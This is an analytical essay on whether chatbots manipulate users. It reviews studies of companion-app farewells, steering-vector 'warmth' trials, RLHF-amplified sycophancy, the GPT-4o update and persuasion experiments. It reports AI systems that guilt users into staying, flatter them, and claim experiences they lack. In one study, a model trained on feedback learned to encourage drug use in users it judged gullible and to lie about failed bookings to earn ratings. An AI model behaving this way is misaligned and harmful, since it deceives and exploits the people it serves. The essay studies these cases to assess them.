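The father who guilt-trips his daughter into visiting may be putting unfair pressure on her even if he is telling the truth about his loneliness. To explain why, we would have to ask whether the guilt is out of proportion to what she owes him, or whether he is using it to stop her from considering anything else, and neither question is about natural selection.

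### Judging the farewells

The consent test gives the clearest result. Someone who says goodbye has withdrawn from the conversation, so an app that ignores her or says she can't leave is disregarding her refusal. Asking about tomorrow's plans seems compatible with her wishes, but repeated pleading does not. The test also allows for fiction. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, some of which may have been possessive by design. A user who chose a jealous vampire has arguably agreed to a dramatic goodbye, as long as the character drops the act when she says she means it.

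Under the rational-agency test, the plea is manipulative because the app tries to keep the user there by claiming a need it doesn't have. The promise of "one more thing" is closer to a novelist's cliffhanger, and becomes a clearer case of manipulation if the app has nothing to add. The test is harder to apply to the reply that forbids the user to leave. Most people who answered that reply or one of the others repeated that they were leaving, so they still seem to have been using their own judgment.

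These experiments show little harm under the outcome test. People lost a minute or two, and in the third experiment those who were promised "one more thing" expected to enjoy continuing about as much as those who got a neutral farewell. The harm may come from repetition. *"Death" of a Chatbot* cites research documenting anxiety, guilt and continued use despite distress among companion app users, but that research doesn't isolate the effect of farewells. To measure that effect, researchers would have to give regular users different farewells for months and compare their sleep, spending and time with other people.

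The evolved-mechanism test is inconclusive for most of the replies, because neither the drive nor its function is certain. Its fourth condition is also unsettled, because the researchers don't know whether developers wrote instructions to resist goodbyes, training rewarded such replies for keeping people online, or the models picked them up from human writing. Flourish shows that a company can avoid these replies, but only the other companies' records could show whether those companies chose to use them.

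## A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot

The farewell experiments lasted about 15 minutes, too short to show how people become attached to a chatbot. Hannah Rose Kirk, who also led the work on socioaffective alignment, ran much longer trials with colleagues in Oxford and at the UK AI Security Institute. They published the results in December 2025 as *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In one trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and were due to answer more questions roughly a month later.

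The researchers studied how people react to relationship-seeking AI, which tries to build a bond with the user by showing personality, simulated emotion and personal interest. Their model also joked, confided in people and claimed experiences that no software has had.

### A dial for warmth

The researchers made the chatbot more or less relationship-seeking by changing the model's internal calculations. Written instructions are the usual way to make a chatbot friendly, but users can talk it out of the role. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in dozens of layers before it produces the next word. The team generated thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and the other aloof, and used them to find another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding this vector at one of the middle layers makes relationship-seeking replies more likely,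 and subtracting it makes aloof replies more likely.

The steered model continues from *h* + λ*v*, where *h* is the model's own list at that layer, *v* is the steering vector, and λ sets the direction and strength of the steering. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five values of λ, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). At 0 the model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, behaved as usual. They also randomly chose whether each person would discuss personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot would remember earlier conversations.

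The steering was hard to override. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation, the steered model's score on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking moved by less than 0.25 points, while the scores of models that relied on written instructions moved by about four.

The dial also changed the model's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Turning the dial from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trials used, raised the model's sycophancy score from 37% to 89%. Some of the effects below may therefore come from agreement rather than warmth, which makes it harder to identify the drive that the model engaged.

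### What changed in four weeks

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot on 100-point scales. In the first session, they rated the warm models (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. About half of the change came from falling ratings for the warm models, which dropped by about 0.17 points a session, or roughly three points over the month. The other half came from rising ratings for the cold models. Participants never found the warm models more helpful than the cold ones.

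Attachment, by contrast, increased over the month in every group, and faster with the warm models, although most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", a measure of what the researchers call separation distress. Ratings averaged 6 points higher with the warm models. People also felt about 10 points better understood by the warm models, but that feeling faded over the month. By the end, those who had used a warm model were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

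The researchers also tried to measure participants' attachment through their behavior. They told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. Staying earned no extra money, yet 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session, which suggests that politeness doesn't fully explain it. But goodbyes were also common with the coldest model, so the warm and cold groups did not differ significantly overall.

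This attachment came with no measurable benefit to emotional or social health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection into one score for each. The difference between warm and cold models was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health, and neither difference was statistically significant. The confidence intervals are narrow enough that an average effect larger than 0.1 standard deviations in either direction is unlikely. Warm models improved people's mood slightly more than cold ones right after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over time.

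People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly lower emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Discussing politics may have helped, rather than discussing personal matters doing harm, because the politics group was better off than people in the single-session trial, while the personal group was about the same. However, the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random, so differences between the trials' participants could account for this pattern.

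### Wanting more while liking less

Wanting is the drive to seek an experience, and liking is the pleasure it gives. The two usually occur together, but not always. The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge based a theory of addiction on this distinction. In their theory, a drug user can crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more.

To look for this split in individuals, the researchers fitted two trend lines for each participant, with separation distress standing for wanting and ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was standing for liking. They then sorted people by whether each line went up or down:

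| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The most quoted result is that 23% of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, described "addiction-like patterns". The data are weaker than that phrase suggests. The study measured "wanting" with one weekly question about sadness, and someone can be sad that a thing has ended without any urge to go back to it. The sorting also ignores how steeply ratings changed, so a one-point drop counts the same as a collapse. And since participants earned £12 an hour, some of the sadness in the last week may have been about losing easy paid work.

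The 23% also includes everyone who talked to a cold model or debated tax policy. To isolate the effect of warmth, the researchers calculated a number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed to something for one extra person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

There was one extra case for every 23 people who had a warm model rather than a cold one, or about 4.3 per 100. Among people who had a warm model and discussed personal matters, there was one extra case for every 11 people, or about 9.1 per 100, compared with those who had a cold model and discussed politics.

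Based on the paper's odds ratios, roughly 21% of people with a cold model came to want it more while liking it less, compared with 25% of those with a warm one. In the comparison that combined warmth with personal conversation, the figures were about 18% and 27%. Most people who showed this pattern with a warm model would probably have shown it with a cold one too. The word "harm" in the formula is a convention, because the study did not show that people with this pattern were worse off.

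### Does the split reveal a failed function?

*Neural steering vectors* describes relationship-seeking AI as mimicking human relationships but "failing to confer the nourishment that they normally offer". This is close to the third condition of the evolved-mechanism test, that an output triggers a drive's usual response without serving the function the drive evolved to serve. An advocate of the test might hope to measure such failures directly. If people keep wanting something that they enjoy less and that does them no good, perhaps the drive is no longer serving its function.

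The inference doesn't hold in general, because wanting and liking can separate when an evolved function succeeds and stay together when it fails. A father who gets up at four in the morning for a crying baby wants to reach her and may not enjoy it at all, yet his drive to care for her is doing what it evolved to do. Someone who drinks diet cola wants the drink and likes it, but her sweet tooth fails to do what it evolved to do, which is to lead her to calories.

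Fading pleasure is also normal between people. The researchers point out that excitement wanes in good marriages while attachment deepens. They think the chatbot case is different because people felt less understood over time, as well as less entertained. That suggests a disappointing relationship, but people have those with each other too, and few would conclude that one of them must be manipulating the other.

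The lack of benefit is also problematic as evidence, because benefiting the user is not the same as serving the function a trait was selected for. Natural selection favoured traits that helped people survive and have children, whether or not those traits made them happy. A loneliness questionnaire measures how people feel about their company. The questions on social connection are closer to a plausible function, because they cover friends and relatives people could call on for help. But we don't need a month-long trial to know that a chatbot, warm or cold, can't give that kind of help. If attachment also evolved to calm people, the warm models may have served that function for a while after each conversation, so the result is inconclusive.

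The trial was also short, with twenty-one conversations of five to ten minutes adding up to three and a half hours at most. But its length is not a good explanation for why the chatbots didn't change participants' social lives, because researchers have found that a human acquaintance could do so in less time.

### Other long trials

Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and her colleagues randomly divided 296 first-semester students into three groups. For two weeks, one group texted a fellow student they didn't know, one chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, and one wrote one sentence a day in a journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only those who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about nine percent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness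 Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' messages, and chatting with Sam left students in a better mood than journaling did.

Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. Li bases this on the observation that students returned a person's kindness more often than the chatbot's. An evolutionary psychologist could add that friendship evolved for mutual help, which would fit the evolved-mechanism test, but Li didn't rely on that explanation. New students are unusually well placed to befriend a stranger on their own campus, so a person's advantage over the chatbot might be smaller for someone who is housebound.

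Other researchers have mostly found small effects or none. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week trial with 981 people, varying the conversation topic and whether participants used text or voice. They found no overall effect of either, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse.

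That last result is a correlation, and someone having a bad month may well talk to a chatbot more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with AI to lower well-being through less contact with people, but the same doubt applies because this longitudinal study had no random assignment.

Some researchers have found benefits. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave undergraduates six weeks' access to Flourish, the well-being app that used no manipulative farewells in De Freitas's audit. Compared with students on a waiting list, its users reported more positive moods and a stronger sense of belonging, and their loneliness fell slightly faster. Depression and anxiety did not change significantly. The students on the waiting list got nothing, so receiving attention and expecting to benefit could explain part of the gain. Two of the researchers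 work for the company behind Flourish, and a third, De Freitas, holds shares in it.

In a smaller study, 34 people over 50 who lived alone used an Amazon Echo for three months and became slightly less lonely. Bennett (2026) reports in *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* that one man's best moment was a video call to his niece on her combine harvester. Flourish also encourages its users to do things with other people. Chatbots may help most with loneliness when they direct users to other people, but neither study separated that effect from the product's other effects.

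A chatbot can also change how people feel about the people already in their lives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who discussed their problems with a flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral one. Both groups spent as much time with other people. The researchers think the flattering chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends.

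### Is a warm chatbot a supernormal stimulus?

In the steering trials, engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at the warmest setting. This suggests that AI companions are not supernormal stimuli in the simplest sense, in which more warmth would produce more response. The researchers compare the pattern to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human.

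A peak doesn't rule out the analogy with supernormal stimuli. Tinbergen's oystercatchers mostly chose a giant egg over a normal one, but presumably even an egg can be too big. However, a stimulus is supernormal only if it draws a stronger response than the natural stimulus, which here is a person. Nobody in the steering trials talked to a person, and setting 0 is the normal behavior of one of Meta's models.

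*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people often rated a chatbot's emotional responses as more supportive than a human's. On that measure, a chatbot's replies may well be supernormal. But people did better than chatbots in two of the longer trials. Li's students were more likely to keep texting their human partner after the study than to keep using Sam. Ibrahim and colleagues found that even users of the flattering chatbot felt slightly better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot. The peak in the steering trials also fits a more ordinary explanation, that people like friendly company but find gushing tiresome.

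The shape of the curve still matters for oversight, because a regulator who looked only for extreme relationship-seeking would miss the setting at which people become most attached. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they became more relationship-seeking by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 corresponded to a setting of about 0.28, not far below the peak.

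### What the outcome test leaves open

Under the outcome test, a chatbot manipulated a user if she scores worse on a chosen measure than she would have without it. Nobody can observe both scores for the same person, so a trial estimates the average difference between two groups. An average of zero could mean that the chatbot had no effect, or that it helped some users and hurt others. The steering trials found no average effect of warmth on emotional health, but this result can't show whether any particular user was manipulated.

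The outcome test also requires deciding what "without it" means. Sam left students in a better mood than keeping a journal did, and no lonelier, but it left them lonelier than texting a classmate did. Whether Sam manipulated the students under this test therefore depends on which of these they would have done otherwise. The steering trials mainly compare warm chatbots with cold ones, so they provide little evidence about whether people would be better off with no chatbot at all.

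Choosing the measure is harder because it also means choosing who judges. A company would probably favour mood straight after a conversation, which tends to improve. A health ministry might prefer time spent with other people. Kirk and colleagues call for balancing immediate well-being against long-term autonomy, but someone has to decide how much weight to give each.

Attachment is not an adequate proxy for harm. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, analysed Reddit posts about AI companions. Posts about AI romantic partners often suggested strong attachment, but signs of disruption to daily life were more common in posts about AI coaches. These are inferences from what people chose to post, so they show only that attachment and disruption can be associated with different products.

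A user may give several answers about whether a chatbot manipulates her, even though she seems the best judge because any complaint would be hers. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people try three chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. That style had lowered satisfaction with human company in the longer trial. Chen (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, followed 16 young adults with AI partners. The participants said the relationship improved their well-being and taught them social skills, but also that it felt like a drug they could not quit.

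A user's standards can change, too. In further results from the 981-person trial, Shi and colleagues report that among people who discussed personal matters with ChatGPT every day for four weeks, the preference for talking to a human about such things fell by 10.3% and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. They treat this as a risk to human connection, but people may equally have tried something and found that it works. The same user may have lost something by her standards on the first day and found a good listener by her standards on the last. Asking people at the start what they hope to keep would at least set the measure before the chatbot could influence it.

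Even with the measure settled, the outcome test misclassifies some cases. Suppose a companion app falsely tells a lonely user that it will be deleted unless she joins a choir. She joins, makes friends and is happier a year later. Because she is better off by every measure, the case doesn't count as manipulation under the test, although the app frightened her into joining and she would be right to resent that.

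AI can also harm people without manipulating them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others and saw more people in person. Yet 84.4% of participants used AI mostly for productivity, and some had asked colleagues for help while they were without it. If a tool for drafting reports makes users lonelier because they no longer need to ask anyone for help, it harms them without manipulating them, just as a dishwasher can deprive a couple of time they spent talking over the washing-up without manipulating them.

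The outcome test is therefore better for measuring how serious a case is than for deciding whether it is manipulation. A regulator could use another test to identify manipulative designs and then use outcomes to decide which to deal with first.

### Verdicts on the warm model

Under the outcome test, the warm model did not manipulate people in the average case, because after a month their emotional and social health was about the same as that of people who used a cold model. If wanting a chatbot more while liking it less counts as a harm in itself, warmth harmed about four in every 100 people, though nobody knows which people were harmed.

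The participants gave informed consent to a study and could stop at any time. Commercial products do worse on the consent test because their users rarely hear that enjoyment may fade while attachment grows. Researchers could explain these results to new users, let them choose how relationship-seeking their chatbot is, and ask again after a month. If most people who understood the results chose a less relationship-seeking chatbot than the company's default, the default would look manipulative under this test.

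Friendliness alone passes the rational-agency test. Participants rated warm and cold models as equally helpful, so they didn't mistake warmth for usefulness. But the warm models also claimed experiences they had never had. After a month, people who had used them were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious, although a friendly manner is no evidence of that. A single session had no such effect. This shift in belief is the clearest sign of manipulation in the trials, and a developer could remove the false claims without making the model cold.

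These trials provide better evidence for the evolved-mechanism test than the farewell experiments do, because the researchers varied the model's social cues in small steps and measured how attachment changed. The results support the first condition, although sycophancy rose along with warmth and may engage a different drive. The third condition remains undecided because the function of attachment is uncertain. The fourth holds in the trials because the researchers chose the warm replies for their effect on people. Whether it holds for a commercial chatbot depends on what the company rewarded in training.

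## Chatbots trained on user approval

Developers usually train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. If training favours flattery for this reason, the fourth condition of the evolved-mechanism test holds even if nobody at the company wanted the chatbot to flatter users.

### From ratings to flattery

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid raters compare pairs of replies to the same message. Developers use the comparisons to build a reward model, which predicts how much raters would like a reply. They then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses mathematically how this process changes a model's tendency to endorse users' false beliefs.

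A simplified example shows how a slight preference can grow. Suppose a chatbot has two possible replies, one flattering and one frank, and at first gives each equally often. Raters prefer the flattering one 60% of the time. In a common version of the method, the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the raters' odds, ln(60/40), or about 0.41. After training,

odds of flattery = original odds × e^(0.41/β)

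where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, the chatbot flatters 60% of the time, just as raters preferred. With β at 0.1, it flatters 98% of the time, although raters chose the frank reply in 40% of comparisons.

### Social reward hacking

AI safety researchers call it "reward hacking" when a system scores well on its objective in a way its designers did not want. The standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. Kirk and colleagues extend the idea to people. In social reward hacking, an AI earns short-term rewards by using social and relational cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions, at the expense of the user's long-term psychological well-being. The rewards might be longer conversations, more personal disclosures or better ratings.

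A chatbot trained on user approval is rewarded when users rate it highly, and users can change their minds about what deserves a high rating. The chatbot can therefore earn better ratings by improving its answers or by making users easier to please. Kirk and colleagues think the second kind of influence may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people at least know how to guard against deliberate manipulators such as scammers.

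Because the definition depends on long-term well-being, flattery that does no lasting harm wouldn't count. Long-term harm is also hard to establish. Adorno, Moharir and Kandala, in *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, simulated a lonely user and found that agents trained on engagement gave immediate relief without reducing the loneliness. But they built the harm from repeated comfort into the simulation, so it doesn't show whether such comfort harms real people.

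### Learning whom to flatter

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a chatbot learns directly from its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the feedback. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more conversations like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated, then repeated the process. They tried four settings:

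| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a table or ticket | Hearing nothing about errors | Claim that failed bookings had succeeded, or discourage booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | Leave out the dangers |
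| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, the chatbot told a chef who had given up heroin that a small dose would be fine on the night of a critic's visit.

The researchers then changed the first setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from notes about their character and encourage harmful behaviour in them, while treating everyone else properly. In one comparison, a restaurant worker called Mateo asked for help with his anger. The chatbot offered to help him find the causes when the notes described him as independent, but told him to assert his dominance over his staff and his wife when they described him as gullible.

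Two attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk people out of booking instead.

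These are early results from a small, outdated model, and no real person took part. The researchers' instructions made some simulated users reward harmful replies, so the experiment shows what training on such ratings can do, but not how common they are. Tests of newer models are only indirectly relevant. In Jiang and colleagues' sales scenarios, some models singled out customers who were short of money, but they did so because of a company's instruction, not training on ratings.

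The simulated users also had no evolved drives, yet training still produced behaviour that earned their approval. With real people, training could just as easily produce behaviour that exploits their wish for praise or their inability to see an error message. Evidence that training selected a behaviour for its effect therefore doesn't show that the effect depends on an evolved drive.

### The GPT-4o update

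OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before launch, a small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and launched the update because the users had responded well.

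User approval therefore influenced the update twice, first in training and then in the decision to launch it. This is unusually direct evidence for the fourth condition in a commercial product, but it is incomplete. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the users in the trial may have liked something other than the flattery.

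### What flattering advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On average, the models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 Reddit disputes in which other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The Decoder describes one poster who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up. These models are now old, and a Reddit vote reflects one community's standards.

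In three experiments with 2,405 Americans, researchers compared flattering replies about personal conflicts with replies that didn't take the user's side. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute.

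Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering replies. In a 2025 preprint covering two of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues report that people rated these replies about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. The flattering chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's perspective.

These experiments compared two styles of reply, so part of the difference may come from the less flattering replies making people doubt themselves. The researchers also asked for ambiguous conflicts in the live experiment, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for.

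Flattery affected people's judgments about equally whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. If flattery worked through a drive to win other people's approval, a warm reply from a person should probably have had more effect. But participants in those experiments were only imagining the dispute, so nobody was approving of them. Flattery had a stronger effect on those who thought the adviser was objective, which suggests that people partly treated it as evidence that they were right.

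### Manipulation without a manipulator

The GPT-4o update is a hard case for accounts of manipulation that require intention. OpenAI presumably wanted the ratings to make ChatGPT more useful, and it is doubtful that the model intended anything. The evolved-mechanism test avoids this problem, but so does at least one other account.

Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) summarizes the philosophical paper "Manipulative Machines". In a hypothetical case, an engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to show people videos that interest them. The algorithm learns to show extremist propaganda, because sympathizers and horrified opponents both keep watching. It seems to manipulate viewers, though the engineer didn't intend it to.

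The paper therefore leaves intention out of its definition. It counts a machine's behaviour as manipulative if the behaviour tends to influence people by bypassing their rational decision-making, and if this tendency partly explains why the behaviour exists. The second requirement excludes coincidences. Suppose Daniel, who is three months sober, sees a stranger who looks like his former partner and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has influenced him without manipulating him, because the effect on Daniel doesn't explain why the stranger looks that way.

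This account combines the rational-agency test with the fourth condition of the evolved-mechanism test. A history of selection makes intention unnecessary, regardless of whether evolved drives are involved. Rival tests can therefore have the same apparent advantage for AI as the evolved-mechanism test.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues are more cautious about dropping intention. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the system's reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal diagram. For example, if a chatbot's reply affects the user's mood, and her mood affects her rating, the chatbot has an incentive to influence her mood.

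An incentive does not guarantee manipulation, because training may never produce the behaviour that would earn the reward. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, for instance when a model copies it from novels or websites. Carroll and colleagues keep a minimal notion of intent that makes no claim about consciousness. A system intends an effect if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. They worry that a definition without intent would include a system that behaved badly once while trying things at random. The fourth condition also excludes that case, because training had not yet favoured the behaviour.

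In *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless* (2021), the philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation is careless. On his account, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method reveals any reasons for it. For example, a meditation app's reminders are manipulative if the designers would have sent them regardless of whether the reminders gave users a reason to meditate. The manipulator must have an aim, but it need not be to deceive or harm. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes this carelessness as negligence and accepts that manipulation can be unintentional.

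Training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings alone can fairly be called careless, because a thumbs-up does not record whether a reply gave the user a good reason or merely pleased her. Carelessness also explains what is wrong with flattering advice. The user wanted to know whether she was in the right, but the chatbot would have said yes even if she wasn't.

However, Klenk's account is broad enough to count many sales pitches as manipulation, as well as parents hurrying a small child along without explaining why. He accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. A regulator using his account would need another way to decide which manipulation to prohibit.

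### Evidence of selection

The evolved-mechanism test needs its fourth condition to exclude coincidences like Daniel's. Suppose a chatbot happens to use one of a widow's husband's phrases, and she talks to it for another hour. The phrase engages her attachment to him without serving that attachment's function, so it could meet the first three conditions, but nobody has manipulated her.

A chatbot that picked up flattery from human writing may affect users in the same way as one that learned it from ratings, but only the second clearly meets the condition. An advocate could reduce this problem by counting retention as selection. If a company discovers the flattery and keeps it because users like it, the flattery is there for its effect, whatever its origin. The condition should also apply to a chatbot's general tendencies, since the chatbot may never have produced a particular sentence before.

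Evidence of selection has to show that flattery itself earned the reward, rather than something that came with it, such as clearer writing. An auditor with access to the company's systems could:

1. Give the reward model pairs of replies that differ only in how flattering they are, and see which score higher.
2. Compare the chatbot before and after training on ratings, as Williams and colleagues did.
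3. Repeat the training without user ratings, or with ratings that reward frankness, and see whether the flattery decreases.
4. Read the launch records to find out why the company chose that version and what it knew about the flattery.

Repeating the training would give the strongest evidence, but it would be expensive for a large model. Comparing the model before and after training is cheaper but can mislead if the test conversations differ from those in training. When only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful replies, standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the chatbot and the original model.

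### How the tests judge flattering advice

Sycophantic advice clearly fails the rational-agency test. A user asks for a judgment and gets approval presented as one, often with the other person's side of the story left out. An auditor can detect this without training records by comparing the chatbot's replies to both parties in the same dispute.

The consent test is harder to apply here because people like flattering replies and want more of them, but probably think they are getting an honest opinion. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply did not weaken its effect, but that is different from telling them that the AI would take their side regardless. By contrast, someone who asks for a pep talk before an interview has agreed to some flattery.

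The result of the outcome test depends on whether the user should have apologized and what happened to the relationship afterwards. Cheng and colleagues' experiments did not track the relationship. The test also counts only harm to the user, but the friend who never gets an apology may be harmed most.

The evolved-mechanism test works better here than it did for the flattered poet. If people evolved to seek approval because it kept their allies close, a chatbot that talks a user out of apologizing may lose her an ally. If they evolved to seek it to learn how others see their conduct, the chatbot misleads her. Flattery defeats both functions, so an auditor would not have to choose between them. The result is less certain if feeling in the right evolved to help people hold their ground in a quarrel, because flattery would then serve that function. The test also misses the chatbot that lied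 about failed bookings, because it exploited what users couldn't see rather than any particular drive.

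## AI persuasion by argument and false claims

Besides applying emotional pressure, a chatbot can change someone's mind by giving good arguments or by making false claims, as the chatbot that lied about failed bookings did. Recent persuasion experiments help separate these methods, and in one of them the researchers used a version of the rational-agency test to decide what to measure.

### Counting manipulative cues

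In March 2026, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Their paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's capacity to reason.

Participants first gave their opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some then read cards whose arguments leaned one way. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative cues and the other not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or investing a bonus. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious, and the researchers told participants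 this at the end.

The team looked for eight cues, such as appeals to fear and false promises, but only in the policy conversations. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. That version was also trying to persuade people, so 8.8% is not an estimate of the rate in everyday use.

More cues did not reliably mean more persuasion. The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side had switched by the end:

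| Topic | Read cards | Talked to the model with only a hidden goal | Talked to the model told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The two versions of the model differed significantly only on health, where nobody had counted the cues. On finance, though, telling the model to use cues made people more likely to move further in the direction they already leaned.

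In the policy conversations, people changed their minds less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These correlations are weak evidence. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons, and a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

Counting cues is also hard. The team used a language model as the judge, and it was accurate about 95% of the time on clear examples. On a set of difficult ones, it matched human raters only 57% of the time. Experts reviewed a small sample of the difficult cases, and their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their agreement with lay raters was slightly below 0. An auditor who applied the rational-agency test in this way would catch blatant cases, but the rest would be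 open to dispute.

### Which cues need an evolved drive?

Akbulut and colleagues chose the eight cues with advice from psychologists, sociologists, political scientists and economists, who considered them the most important threats to people's deliberation. They did not look for evolved drives behind the cues, so the last column of this table is guesswork:

| Cue | What the model does | Possible evolved drive |
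|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates or invents a danger | Avoiding danger |
| Appeal to guilt | Makes the user feel she has acted badly | Repairing relationships |
| Conformity pressure | Presses her to do what others do | Keeping in good standing with a group |
| Othering and maligning | Blames an out-group without good grounds | Loyalty to one's own group |
| False urgency or scarcity | Invents a deadline or shortage | Securing what is running out |
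| Doubt in her environment | Undermines her trust in other people or institutions | Wariness of being deceived, perhaps |
| Doubt in her own perception | Makes her distrust her memory or judgment | None obvious |
| False promise | Offers a reward that it cannot deliver | None needed |

Fear is the best candidate. Other animals clearly share it, and few dispute its function. When a chatbot invents a danger, the user's fear doesn't protect her from anything, so the case meets the first three conditions of the evolved-mechanism test. Fear may have evolved to produce many false alarms, since running from a harmless rustle does far less harm than ignoring a predator, but the case would still meet those conditions.

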